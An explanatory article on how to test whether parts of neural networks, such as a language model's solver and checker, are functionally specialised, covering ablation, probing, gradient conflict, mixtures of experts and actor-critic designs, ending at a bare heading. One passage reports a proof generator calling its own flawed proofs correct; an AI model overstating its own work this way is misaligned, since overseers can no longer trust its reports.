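# How to test whether a component of a trained neural network is functionally specialised

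## What functional specialisation means and how it is tested

A component of a trained neural network is functionally specialised if it does a job that the other components do not, and the system depends on it for that job. The idea comes from the study of the brain, where a small injury can leave a patient unable to recognise faces while nearly all other abilities remain intact. Researchers now apply it to artificial networks and to systems made of several networks. For example, an engineer might describe a system for mathematics problems as a solver, which writes answers, and a checker, which judges them. A test of specialisation would have to show whether these are two functions or one function run twice.

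*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines a solver as a language model that takes a problem and returns a solution, and a verifier, or checker, as one that takes a problem and a solution and returns a yes or a no. These definitions describe tasks, and one model can do both. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking, had three models check their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. All three judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps, so checking was the easier task. This result does not show whether any part of those models does the checking and not the solving.

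### Parameters, activations, losses and gradients

A neural network is a long calculation made of many small, similar steps. Its parameters are the stored numbers in that calculation, mostly the strengths of the connections between units (also called neurons), and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results, which the network computes afresh for every input. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) writes the solver's parameters as θ and the checker's as φ. The checker is a function v(x, y; φ) that takes a problem x and a solution y and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely y is to be correct. If one network both solves and checks, θ and φ are the same numbers and only the input differs.

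Training sets the parameters. It needs a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly, and so the formal statement of what the network is trained to do. It also needs the gradient of that loss: a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope:

new θ = old θ − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

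Suppose a network has a single parameter w that multiplies its input. With w = 1 and an input of 2, the output is 2. If the right answer is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16 and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a step size of 0.05, one update raises w to 1.8, which raises the output to 3.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Training a large model repeats this process over billions of parameters and many examples. In reinforcement learning, the trainer specifies a reward to raise instead of a loss to lower, so the method is the same with the sign reversed.

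A component is any part that a researcher can single out for testing. It may be a group of neurons, a sub-network, or a whole copy of a model inside a larger system. It may also be a subspace, which is a set of directions in the network's activity that spread over many neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) removes subspaces in its experiments.

### What specialisation is not

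A network is structurally modular to the degree that connections are dense inside groups of units and sparse between them. Researchers usually measure this with Q, which compares the clustering of the connections with what random wiring would give. They can compute Q without running the network on a task, so it cannot show what the groups do. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found only weak specialisation in small two-module networks whose Q counts as very modular. A solver and a checker that run on separate machines and exchange only text are about as structurally modular as a system can be, but they may still be two copies of one model.

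A component's importance is how much overall performance falls when a researcher removes it. The usual way to measure this is ablation, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying network internals, describes as disabling an element, typically by setting its values to zero or to their average, and observing what changes. If a researcher disables the part of a model that reads the problem's text, performance on both solving and checking collapses, so that part is very important but specialised for neither task. The relevant measure for specialisation is selectivity, which is how unequally the drop in performance is spread across tasks. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) measures selectivity in image-classification networks by assigning each class of input to the module that dominates it, ablating one module, and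 comparing the drop in accuracy on that module's own classes with the drop on all the others.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison in six large language models. For each of 46 tasks, they identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, overwrote their activity, and measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The results for individual domains show why importance and selectivity need separate names. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons reduced accuracy by 32.0% in their own domain and 3.0% elsewhere, while ablating language neurons reduced it by 20.4% and under 0.5%. The formal-reasoning neurons were therefore more important, but the language neurons were much more selective, with a ratio of same-domain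 to other-domain loss of about 44 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1.

Diverse outputs are even weaker evidence of specialisation. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so one solver may well return two different proofs when asked the same question twice. Over many such pairs, the first and second runs would be statistically indistinguishable.

Structural differences inside a network can also be mistaken for functional specialisation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for circuits, small sets of connections that are enough to reproduce a behaviour. They searched separately for circuits that copy common words and circuits that copy rare words from earlier in a sequence. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. A shared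 core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They call this structural difference without a matching functional difference phantom specialisation. Their method could also detect real specialisation. In six small networks trained to copy under one cue and to answer from memory under another, it found circuits that differed in function as well as structure.

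A component may also have a label given by its designer. In *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), a system of cooperating agents for mathematics, the Reasoner and the Verifier get their roles from definition files, written skills and instructions. Such a file records what the designer wants an agent to do, but it is not evidence that the agent does only that, or that no other agent could do it. Models acting purely as solvers, for example, also check. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of such outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family.

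A part can also do a distinct job well while the system makes little use of it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition problems to a planner, a solver and a reviewer, all played by the same language model. The reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, but when its critique was useful, the solver's next answer changed in only 33.6% of cases. In an alternative design, three peers discussed one shared answer and all had to approve it. Their warnings were less reliable (64%), but useful critique changed the answer in 93.5% of cases, and the system solved more problems. The two designs differ in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. It does show that a checker can be accurate without the system relying on it, so a claim of specialisation needs evidence of both.

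### Four properties of a functional module

Psychologists and philosophers worked on this problem long before engineers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the nine marks of a mental module that the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed in 1983. They include fast processing, operation outside conscious control, and innateness, which have no obvious counterpart when the question is about solvers and checkers. Béna and Goodman drew on Fodor, and on a later refinement by Shallice and Cooper in *The Organisation of Mind*, for four properties that suit a network better.

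| Property | What it requires | Test | What it would mean for the checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-function | The module does only part of a larger job | Probing: train a small separate network to read a given fact from the module's activations | Its activations reveal whether an answer is right, but are little use for producing one |
| Domain specificity | The module responds to only some kinds of input | Correlation: hold one feature of the input fixed, vary the rest, and see whether the activations stay alike | Its activity follows the errors in an answer, whatever the topic |
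| Separate modifiability | Damage to one module leaves the others working | Ablation | Without it the system still writes answers as well as before, but stops catching mistakes |
| Information encapsulation | The module has restricted access to information outside its own state | Isolation: limit what the module receives, then change something elsewhere and see whether its output moves | Its verdict on a fixed answer does not depend on the solver's private working |

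Béna and Goodman turn each of the first three into a number. Encapsulation gets no score of its own, although they control directly how many connections run between the modules. Their networks have two modules and two sub-tasks, recognising digit 0 and recognising digit 1 (the names of the two input images). For module m and digit k they take a raw measure M, such as the accuracy of a probe, and rescale it so that the base value b, here chance accuracy, becomes 0 and perfect performance stays at 1:

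M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

A module's specialisation is the difference F(m) = M̄(m, 0) − M̄(m, 1), and the network's is half the absolute difference between its two modules' values, |F(0) − F(1)| / 2. Suppose chance is 0.1 and a probe on one module reads digit 0 with accuracy 0.91 and digit 1 with accuracy 0.37. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these become 0.9 and 0.3, and the difference is 0.6. If the other module's rescaled values are 0.3 and 0.9, its difference is −0.6 and the network scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If probes on both modules read both digits perfectly, the network scores 0.

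Probing and correlation have a weakness in common: they show that information is present in a module and not that the rest of the network uses it. Ablation gets closer to use, which is why separate modifiability carries so much of the weight. (It is not on Fodor's list under that name. The nearest item is that modules break down in characteristic and specific ways.)

The psychologist Sternberg (1999) gives separate modifiability a sharper form that does not require damage. The test is whether there are two factors, F and G, such that changing F affects part A but not part B, and changing G affects B but not A. For the solver and the checker, F could be extra training in solving and G extra training in checking. Some evidence on one half of this test goes against separation, because training in checking also affected solving. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*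 (2026), models trained only to check their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, across six mathematics benchmarks. Those experiments used one set of parameters for both tasks, so they provide no evidence about a checker with its own parameters.

The solver and the checker are also hard to test separately because the checker depends on the solver's output. If the solver is disabled, the checker has nothing sensible to check, so its contribution is lost too. The philosopher Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, argues that this dependence does not necessarily make them one function. He distinguishes a part's workings, the operations it carries out, from its uses, the larger tasks those operations serve. A part is functionally independent of another with respect to a working if it performs that working and could still do so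 if the other part did nothing, provided the information it needs came from elsewhere. This suggests testing the checker on a fixed set of answers from another source as well as inside the running system. Bergeron's criterion is also stricter than ablation in that two systems that share parts cannot be independent, which rules out a solver and a checker that are the same network under two sets of instructions.

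### What each kind of evidence addresses

Separate training losses show what each part was trained for, but they don't settle whether the parts are functionally specialised. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to match the scores that human experts gave to proofs, with a reward of 1 minus the gap between its score and theirs. They trained a proof generator to earn high scores from that verifier. At first the two behaved differently. When asked to write and assess a proof in one go, the generator tended to call it correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. But the generator had started from the verifier's parameters, and Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for honest self-assessment as well. In their largest search, a single final model with one set of parameters did both jobs, even though the system had been trained with two different rewards.

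Isolation limits what one part of a network can share with the others. Two parts can share parameters, receive gradients from each other's losses during training, or use each other's activations as input at run time. Preventing this sharing removes ways for the parts to merge their work but does not force them to divide it, since two fully isolated networks may learn exactly the same thing.

Ablation tests what a network needs a component for. It gives the most direct evidence that the network depends on the component, but it gives little evidence of how that dependence arose or whether a copy of another component would have worked as well.

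Testing that last possibility requires a sampling control, which compares the solver and checker with the solver alone, run many times, with a simple rule for choosing among its answers. Both setups should use a similar number of tokens (word fragments). In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the pipeline with a reviewer solved 85.2% of problems and a single agent with repeated attempts solved 78.8%. But the pipeline used about 400,000 tokens per problem and the single agent used 48,000, so the difference of 6.4 percentage points could come partly from the extra tokens rather than from dividing the work.

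A useful measure here is Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, which is the share of correct answers among those the checker accepts, minus the share of correct answers among all the solver's answers. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, the gain was smaller when the solver and checker were more alike, and smallest when a model checked its own work. That is roughly what one would expect if a second run of the same model adds little to the first. But even a large gain would not prove specialisation, because a different model brings different knowledge to every task, including solving.

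He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain why no single tool could do all of this. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, what procedure it uses, and which physical parts carry it out. A sampling control compares what systems achieve, which is the first level, while ablation acts on their parts, which is the third. Evidence at one level constrains the answer at another but does not settle it.

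The tests also come from separate literatures. The first comes from work on training objectives, the second from the design of modular networks, the third from lesion studies and the analysis of trained networks, and the fourth from research on using more computation per question. No accepted standard combines them. Even for the narrower problem of measuring functional modularity, Béna and Goodman note that there is no consensus like the one around Q as a measure of structural modularity.

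There is also no agreed point at which a component becomes specialised. Under Bergeron's all-or-nothing definition, a system is specialised for an operation if it performs all or part of that operation whenever it is active. A checker that occasionally repairs an answer would not qualify. But most measurements on networks give a degree of specialisation, and Fodor asked only that a system be modular "to some interesting extent". A claim that the checker is specialised therefore needs a sub-task, another component to compare it with, and the size of the difference between them.

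## When different training losses produce different functions

Engineers who want a solver and a checker to do different jobs usually start by giving them different losses. The solver's loss is high when its answer is wrong, and the checker's is high when its verdict is wrong. A loss can change a component only through the gradient that reaches the component's parameters, so two losses may produce two functions or one, depending on which parameters their gradients reach.

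### Gradients on separate and shared parameters

Suppose first that the solver and the checker have no parameters in common. With θ and φ for their parameters, as before, and η for the step size, one training step is

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the solving loss with respect to θ)

new φ = φ − η × (gradient of the checking loss with respect to φ)

The solving loss does not depend on φ, so its slope with respect to every number in φ is zero, and the same goes for the checking loss and θ. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, write this condition down as a pair of zero cross-gradients and point out that training then splits into two independent problems. Each set of parameters heads for a minimum of its own loss. (One link can remain: if the checker trains on the solver's answers, its examples change as the solver changes.)

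Networks with several tasks often share most of their layers, called the trunk, and end in a small separate head for each task. The trunk's parameters s receive both gradients. Writing g₁ for the gradient of the solving loss with respect to s, and g₂ for that of the checking loss, the update is

new s = s − η × (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are weights. Most methods of training on several tasks fit this form and differ in how they set the weights, as Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, explain. The simplest method keeps them constant.

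How much one loss disturbs the other depends on the angle between the gradients. According to *Recon* (2023), a small step that follows g₁ alone changes the checking loss by about −η(g₁ · g₂), where the dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

A positive cosine means that a small step for one task also helps the other, and a cosine near zero means that the step has little effect on the other task. A negative cosine means that the step harms the other task, and the gradients are then said to conflict. For example, if a trunk has two parameters and the task gradients are g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 2), the dot product is −1 and the cosine is about −0.14, a mild conflict. With equal weights of ½, the combined gradient is (1, 1.5), so training lowers the first parameter,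 although the checking loss (g₂) alone would raise it.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) used this definition of conflict and proposed a way to remove it. When the cosine is negative, the method subtracts from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the example, g₁ becomes (2.8, 1.4), which is at right angles to g₂. The trunk stays shared throughout, so an absence of conflict doesn't show that its parts have specialised. Conflict isn't always harmful either. The paper's hypothesis was that it does damage when the loss also curves sharply upwards and one gradient is much larger than the other.

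How often the gradients of two losses have a negative cosine means little without the size of the cosines, because two unrelated gradients would also have a negative cosine about half the time. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports that 53.8% of the cosines were negative in a network that learned both to write radiology reports and to satisfy clinical constraints, and takes this figure as confirmation of an intrinsic conflict.

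Gradient alignment also depends on the examples used to compute the gradients. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between gradient alignment and the observed relations between tasks when all the gradients came from the same molecules. The correlation fell steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules, because the alignment then also reflected differences between the molecules. A solver reads problems while a checker reads problems with solutions, so a low cosine between their gradients could come from the inputs alone.

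It is also unclear how conflict depends on a network's size. Royer and colleagues found that conflicts arise in ordinary training and hardly change with size, even though larger networks gained more from joint training. Wu and colleagues, however, report that competition weakens as a shared layer grows. Their smallest networks had a single hidden unit, whereas Royer and colleagues used image models of ordinary size, so the weakening may be confined to networks too small for their tasks.

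### The 1991 mixture of experts

Components can get different gradients even when they all share one loss. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained systems of small networks called experts, along with a gating network that reads each input and gives every expert a weight. With d for the desired output, oᵢ for the output of expert i and pᵢ for its weight (the weights sum to 1), earlier systems had used the error

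E = ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖²

This compares the target with a blend of all the experts. Jacobs and colleagues replaced it with

E = Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖²

which compares the target with each expert separately and then averages the errors. The gate's weights now act as the probabilities of picking each expert to answer alone. The two formulas look alike, but their slopes with respect to one expert's output do not:

- blend: −2pᵢ(d − Σ pⱼoⱼ)
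- separate comparison: −2pᵢ(d − oᵢ)

The bracketed term in the first slope is the error of the experts' combined output, so each expert's training depends on what all the others output. In the second slope, the bracketed term is the expert's own error.

Suppose the target is 5 and two experts with equal weights output 4 and 10, so their blend is 7. Under the first error, the slope for the first expert is +2, so training lowers its output from 4, away from the target, to offset the second expert. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton gives this as the reason averaging is bad. Under the second error, the slopes are −1 for the first expert and +5 for the second, so both outputs move towards the target.

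Training the gate also helps the experts specialise. The gate computes each weight pᵢ from a raw score xᵢ, and the slope of the second error with respect to xᵢ is pᵢ(‖d − oᵢ‖² − E). In the example, the experts' squared errors are 1 and 25, and their average, E, is 13. The slopes are therefore −6 and +6, so training shifts weight towards the first expert on inputs like this one. The larger weight gives that expert larger gradients on similar inputs, and it improves further on them. Jacobs and colleagues say that the first error makes experts cooperate and the second makes them compete. *MoE-SPNet* (2018), a paper on a system for labelling the parts of a scene, adds that the cooperative error tends to make each expert cover the whole problem.

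In practice Jacobs and colleagues used a third error, which performed better than the second:

E = −log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²)

The slope of this error for expert i is −hᵢ(d − oᵢ), where hᵢ is the expert's share of the sum inside the logarithm. In the example, the first expert's share is over 99.999%, so it gets nearly all the training on this case. Under the second error, the worse expert was adjusted more.

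They tested the system on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two frequencies from each recording. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. At first the gate weighted all experts equally, and they all moved towards the line that a single expert would learn for all four vowels. Then some happened to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and the experts diverged. In one run with eight experts, one handled the first pair and two shared the second. The system needed only about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters, but every system got 90% of the test cases right. In all runs the gate used only two or three experts. Later designs counter this problem with a load-balancing loss, which rewards even use of the experts.

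The loss did not determine how the experts divided the task, so knowing its formula was not enough to predict what a given expert would do. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, used a similar competitive error on ten vowels and varied the gate's input while keeping the error formula the same. When the gate received only the sound frequencies, the experts divided the vowels roughly by tongue position, and one expert always took all four front vowels. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided the speakers. In a typical run, one expert handled 84% of the men and another handled 87% of the children.

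Experts can also become local without competing. In *From Isolation to Cooperation*, each expert minimises its own penalised error over a limited region of the inputs. The experts train independently, and the system blends their predictions only when producing an output.

### Actor and critic

Reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test of two losses, because many of its systems have two parts with different targets. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined several such systems, including the widely used algorithm PPO. Its actor maximises the average of

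min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) + βH

Here r is the probability of an action under the current policy divided by its probability before the round of updates. A, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the critic had predicted. The clip function keeps r within ε of 1, which limits how far the policy can profit from one round of updates, and βH is a bonus for keeping some randomness. The critic minimises the average of

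(predicted value − target value)²

In the shared design, one trunk turns the screen image into a list of features, which two heads take as input. In the decoupled design, the actor and the critic each have their own trunk. Both designs use the same two losses, so comparing them can show what those losses do when they no longer act on shared parameters.

To describe the features, Garcin and colleagues estimated mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero when knowing X doesn't help you guess Y. They took four such measures on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with levels generated by a program. The table gives the changes for PPO relative to the shared trunk.

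| Information in the features about | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The level being played | Overfitting to the training levels | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | Predicting future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive moments | Working out what the agent did | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next moment | Telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

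Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary inspector on an assembly line. The inspector only has to know whether the current part is good or defective to act well, but to predict the total reward it has to know how many parts remain, which depends on the level. The actor's smallest adequate set of features therefore has two states, and the current state doesn't help predict the next. The critic's smallest set has a state for every possible value. An actor that could see only the critic's features could not tell good parts from defective ones, and its best policy would be to reject everything. The two losses therefore have different optima in this example, and a component that is optimal for one does not work for the other.

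The measurements on real agents are less decisive. The training schedule changed along with the trunks: on Procgen the shared network made three passes over each batch of data for both tasks, while the decoupled actor made one and the decoupled critic nine. Some of the differences in the table could come from that. (Extra parameters are a less likely explanation for the better scores of decoupled agents, which also beat a shared model with four times as many parameters.)

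After decoupling, the actor's features held 37% more information about the value of the current state, although the gradient of the critic's loss no longer reached them. The critic still affects the actor through the advantage A, and so it affects which situations the agent gets into. Garcin and colleagues found that the observations contained more information about value after decoupling, while the actor's trunk extracted about the same share of it (90.1%, compared with 89.3% before). The share of level information that the trunk extracted fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, so the drop in the actor's level information reflects a change in what the trunk extracts.

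Like probes, these measures show what the features contain, but not what the actor's head uses. None of them is an ablation. In decoupled PPO, the critic influences the actor only during training, so ablating it in a trained agent would leave every action unchanged, even though the agent could not have learned the same way without it.

### Generators and critics from one language model

Losses can also differ when their formulas are identical, because a training loss is an average over examples. If the examples change, so do its slopes and its minimum. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, used this to turn copies of one language model into generators, which write first answers, and critics, which revise them. Finetuning means further training of an already trained model. One round of the method works as follows:

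1. Copy the model to make three generators and three critics.
2. Each generator answers every training problem.
3. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a new one.
4. Take the most common answer in the last round as correct. The method uses no answer key.
5. Finetune each generator on those of its own first answers that match the majority.
6. Finetune each critic on sequences of answers that end in agreement with the majority. Some of these start from a wrong answer and correct it, and the rest are right from the start. A weight w sets the mix.

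A new round can then start from the finetuned copies. Generators and critics get the same kind of finetuning, although for one model, Phi-3, the critics trained at a tenth of the generators' learning rate and for half as long.

Subramaniam and colleagues tested the method with 500 training problems and 500 others. The table shows the percentage correct after one round on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

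| Model | Debate without finetuning | One finetuned model in debate | Finetuned generators, no critics | Full method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral | 18.2 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 57.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the full method, which trains models separately, and a version that finetunes one model and has copies of it debate each other. Separate training added 2.0 to 5.0 points, with a standard error of about 2 points on most scores. It mattered more over several rounds. After five rounds of the full method, Phi-3 had risen from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, while the single-model version stopped improving after the first round and then got worse.

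Without critics, the separately trained generators scored below the single finetuned model in all four cases, by 6.0 points for GPT-3.5, 1.9 for LLaMA-3 and only 0.2 for the other two, so diversity among the generators was not enough to produce the gain. This suggests that the critics do a distinct job but doesn't establish it, because the experiment compares training recipes and does not ablate a trained component. Leaving out the critics also removes a stage of revision that any competent model might have filled.

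In another control, Subramaniam and colleagues gave each copy of LLaMA-3 an identifier and a description of its role, such as critic, but did not finetune the copies separately. This setup scored 50.8%, about the same as plain debate, so role descriptions alone did not reproduce the gain from training models for their roles.

They also offer a small mathematical model of how identical copies drift apart. Each copy starts with a skill of about 0.33 in three topics and trains on the questions it gets right. A topic with skill S grows by a factor of 1 + S, and the model then rescales the three skills to sum to 1. If chance puts a copy at 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, one round takes it to about 0.367, 0.317 and 0.317, and the gap keeps widening. The result depends heavily on the rescaling, which stands for limited capacity and makes every gain in one topic a loss in the others. With capacity to spare,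 a real network could improve at all three.

### Where losses and functions come apart

Two different losses can be lowest at the same weights. In the earlier network with one parameter w, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, the squared error has a slope of −16 at w = 1, while the absolute error has a slope of −2. Both are lowest at w = 3, so two separate networks, each trained fully on one of these losses, would end up identical. The losses for solving and checking differ more than these two do, but the finding that training only on checking also teaches solving suggests that they reward much of the same thing.

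A shared trunk can also serve two different losses. Wu and colleagues trained small networks on pairs of tasks, with a common hidden layer and a separate head for each task. With two hidden units, the hardest pair averaged only 76% accuracy on each task. With seven or more, both tasks reached 100% in all 100 runs. The losses still differed, but the layer no longer had to trade accuracy on one task for accuracy on the other. In a larger example, the final DeepSeekMath-V2 model both wrote and judged proofs.

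Parts of a network can also specialise without having separate losses. The vowel experts specialised under a single error for the whole system, and the selective groups of neurons that Han and colleagues ablated are in models trained mainly to predict the next word. These parts receive different gradients, as separately trained parts do, but a single loss can produce that difference.

A distinct loss is therefore neither necessary for specialisation nor enough to establish it. It is the strongest evidence when the two losses have different optima and each trains parameters that the other's gradient does not reach, either because the parameters are separate or because the trainer blocks the gradient. The researcher then knows a cause for the components to differ, which can't be learned by observing the finished network. Where both components accept the same inputs, the researcher can also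 score each of them on both losses. If the checker does as well as the solver on the solving loss, and the solver does as well as the checker on the checking loss, then training them differently has not given them different functions. Subramaniam and colleagues could have made this comparison, because they trained generators and critics from the same base model, but they did not exchange them.

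## Isolating parameters, gradients and internal state

Parameters, gradients and activations can each link two components, and engineers can cut any one of these links and leave the others in place. Describing a checker as isolated from a solver therefore leaves unclear which links were cut.

### Three kinds of isolation

Two components have separate parameters if no parameter belongs to both. They have separate gradients if the training signal for one never changes the other's parameters. They have separate activations if neither reads the other's intermediate results or memory.

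Two copies of a language model running on different machines have identical parameters but separate activations. The second copy can't use the first copy's intermediate results unless someone sends them as text. Systems of agents with separate contexts often have this form. But both copies compute the same function, so swapping their inputs would also swap their behaviour.

When two heads share one trunk, each head has its own parameters, but both receive the same features, so any disturbance in the trunk reaches both.

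Separate parameters do not guarantee separate gradients either. Suppose a solver turns a problem x into an activation h = θx, and a checker reads h and returns v = φh. With x = 1, θ = 2 and φ = 3, the checker returns 6. If the right value is 5, the squared error is 1, and its slopes are

- with respect to φ: 2(v − 5)h = 4
- with respect to θ: 2(v − 5)φx = 6

The checking loss therefore changes the solver's parameter more than the checker's own. An engineer can prevent it from changing the solver's parameter with a stop-gradient, which passes a number forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing the slopes. The checker still returns 6, but the slope with respect to θ is now zero.

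| Arrangement | Parameters | Gradients | Activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two copies of one model that exchange text | Shared | Shared in joint training | Separate |
| Two heads on one trunk | Separate in the heads only | Separate in the heads, mixed in the trunk | Shared |
| A checker that reads the solver's activations | Separate | The checking loss also reaches the solver | Shared |
| The same checker behind a stop-gradient | Separate | Separate | Shared |
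| Two networks with their own losses that exchange text | Separate | Separate | Separate |

### Béna and Goodman's two-module networks

Béna and Goodman built small networks of two modules, with n neurons each, in which they could adjust the exchange of activations between modules connection by connection. The modules are recurrent, so at every time step they compute their activations from the input and the previous step's activations. All neurons within a module connect to each other, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections between the modules exists in each direction.

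In the main version, each module sees one image of a handwritten digit, and the network must give two answers. If one digit is odd and the other even, the correct answers are the first digit and then the second. Otherwise, the order is reversed. For example, 3 and 8 give 3, 8, while 3 and 5 give 5, 3. The task is about as easy to divide as a joint task can be, because each module can do its share by recognising its own digit and receiving a single bit from the other module indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

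Structural modularity Q is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that random wiring would put there. The two modules contain 2n² internal connections, and 2pn² run between them, so the internal share is 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would give one half. Therefore

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and approaches 0.5 as the connections between them disappear. With 25 neurons per module, about 69 connections in each direction give a Q of 0.4, and one in each direction gives 0.498.

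Béna and Goodman scored each module on each digit by probing, correlation and ablation, and computed their specialisation index (0 for no specialisation, 1 for a complete split) from each set of scores. For the ablation score, they trained a new readout on both modules together, blanked one module, and checked which digit the readout could no longer identify. Like probing, this tests a readout they added afterwards, so it shows where a digit's identity is available but not whether the network's own answers depend on it.

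All three scores showed weak specialisation even above a Q of 0.4, with a sharp increase only near the limit of 0.5. Q hardly changes between 69 connections and one, but this is the range that matters for a task that needs one bit.

Specialisation also depended on the inputs. When Béna and Goodman made the two digits match more often than chance, specialisation fell, because recognising one digit then provided much information about the other. Specialisation rose when they replaced the digits with letters from two different sets, one set per module.

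Limited resources also made the modules more specialised. The number of connections between modules had the most influence when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules divided the work once a single one was too small to recognise both. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output increased specialisation. Giving each module its own output reduced it, because one module often ended up making all the decisions and so needed information about both digits. This could also be called a division of labour, between a module that makes the decisions and one that supplies context, but the index counts it as a lack of specialisation.

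The index also changed while a network was running. In networks with many connections between modules, specialisation dropped as soon as the modules first communicated. Specialisation then stayed level with a still image but kept falling with noisy images, which provide new evidence at every step. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other one. A single score from the last time step can therefore miss a division of labour that existed two steps earlier.

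The connections between modules carry activations forwards and, during training, gradients backwards. Removing them restricts both, so the results do not show which restriction had the effect.

### Penalising shared information

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, left the wiring alone and penalised the overlap in what two groups of neurons carry. They split the neurons of a recurrent network into equal halves and trained it on

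L = (task loss) + λ₁ × ½ × (sum of squared weights) + λ₂ × Î

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are constants, and Î is an estimate of the mutual information between the two halves' activations. The formula does not assign a task to either half.

Mutual information is hard to compute for many neurons at once, so a second network, T, estimates it. T receives one activity pattern from each half and returns a number. Its training raises

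(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of exp T over shuffled pairs)

A real pair takes both halves from the same moment, and a shuffled pair takes them from different moments. If the halves are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the expression cannot rise above zero. If the halves share information, T can learn to score real pairs higher. T takes 20 training steps for each step of the main network, which is trained to lower the same expression. The estimate is a lower bound, so it could miss some of the dependence if T is poor.

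In one task the network had to store two on/off settings, each controlled by its own input pulses. Tomoda and colleagues measured separability, which is 1 if each half's activity correlates with a different output and 0 if neither half's activity correlates more with one output than the other. Over 20 runs it averaged 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without. Every run solved the task in both conditions, and the errors did not differ significantly. The task therefore did not by itself favour this division.

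In ten of the runs with the penalty, the recurrent weights also formed two modules, but more slowly than the correlations between neurons did. In a second task, separating two mixed chaotic signals, leaving out the term for squared weights reduced structural modularity from 0.088 to 0.013, while the modularity of the correlations stayed at about 0.38. Specialisation therefore appeared here with little structural modularity, the reverse of what Béna and Goodman found.

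The other ten runs of the memory task did not form clear structural modules. In the one Tomoda and colleagues show in detail, the second half handled both settings and the first produced mostly noise. This still satisfies the penalty, because a group that carries no information has none in common with the other group. Low mutual information is therefore compatible with two specialised groups, but also with one group that handles both settings and another that contributes little.

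### Gradient routing

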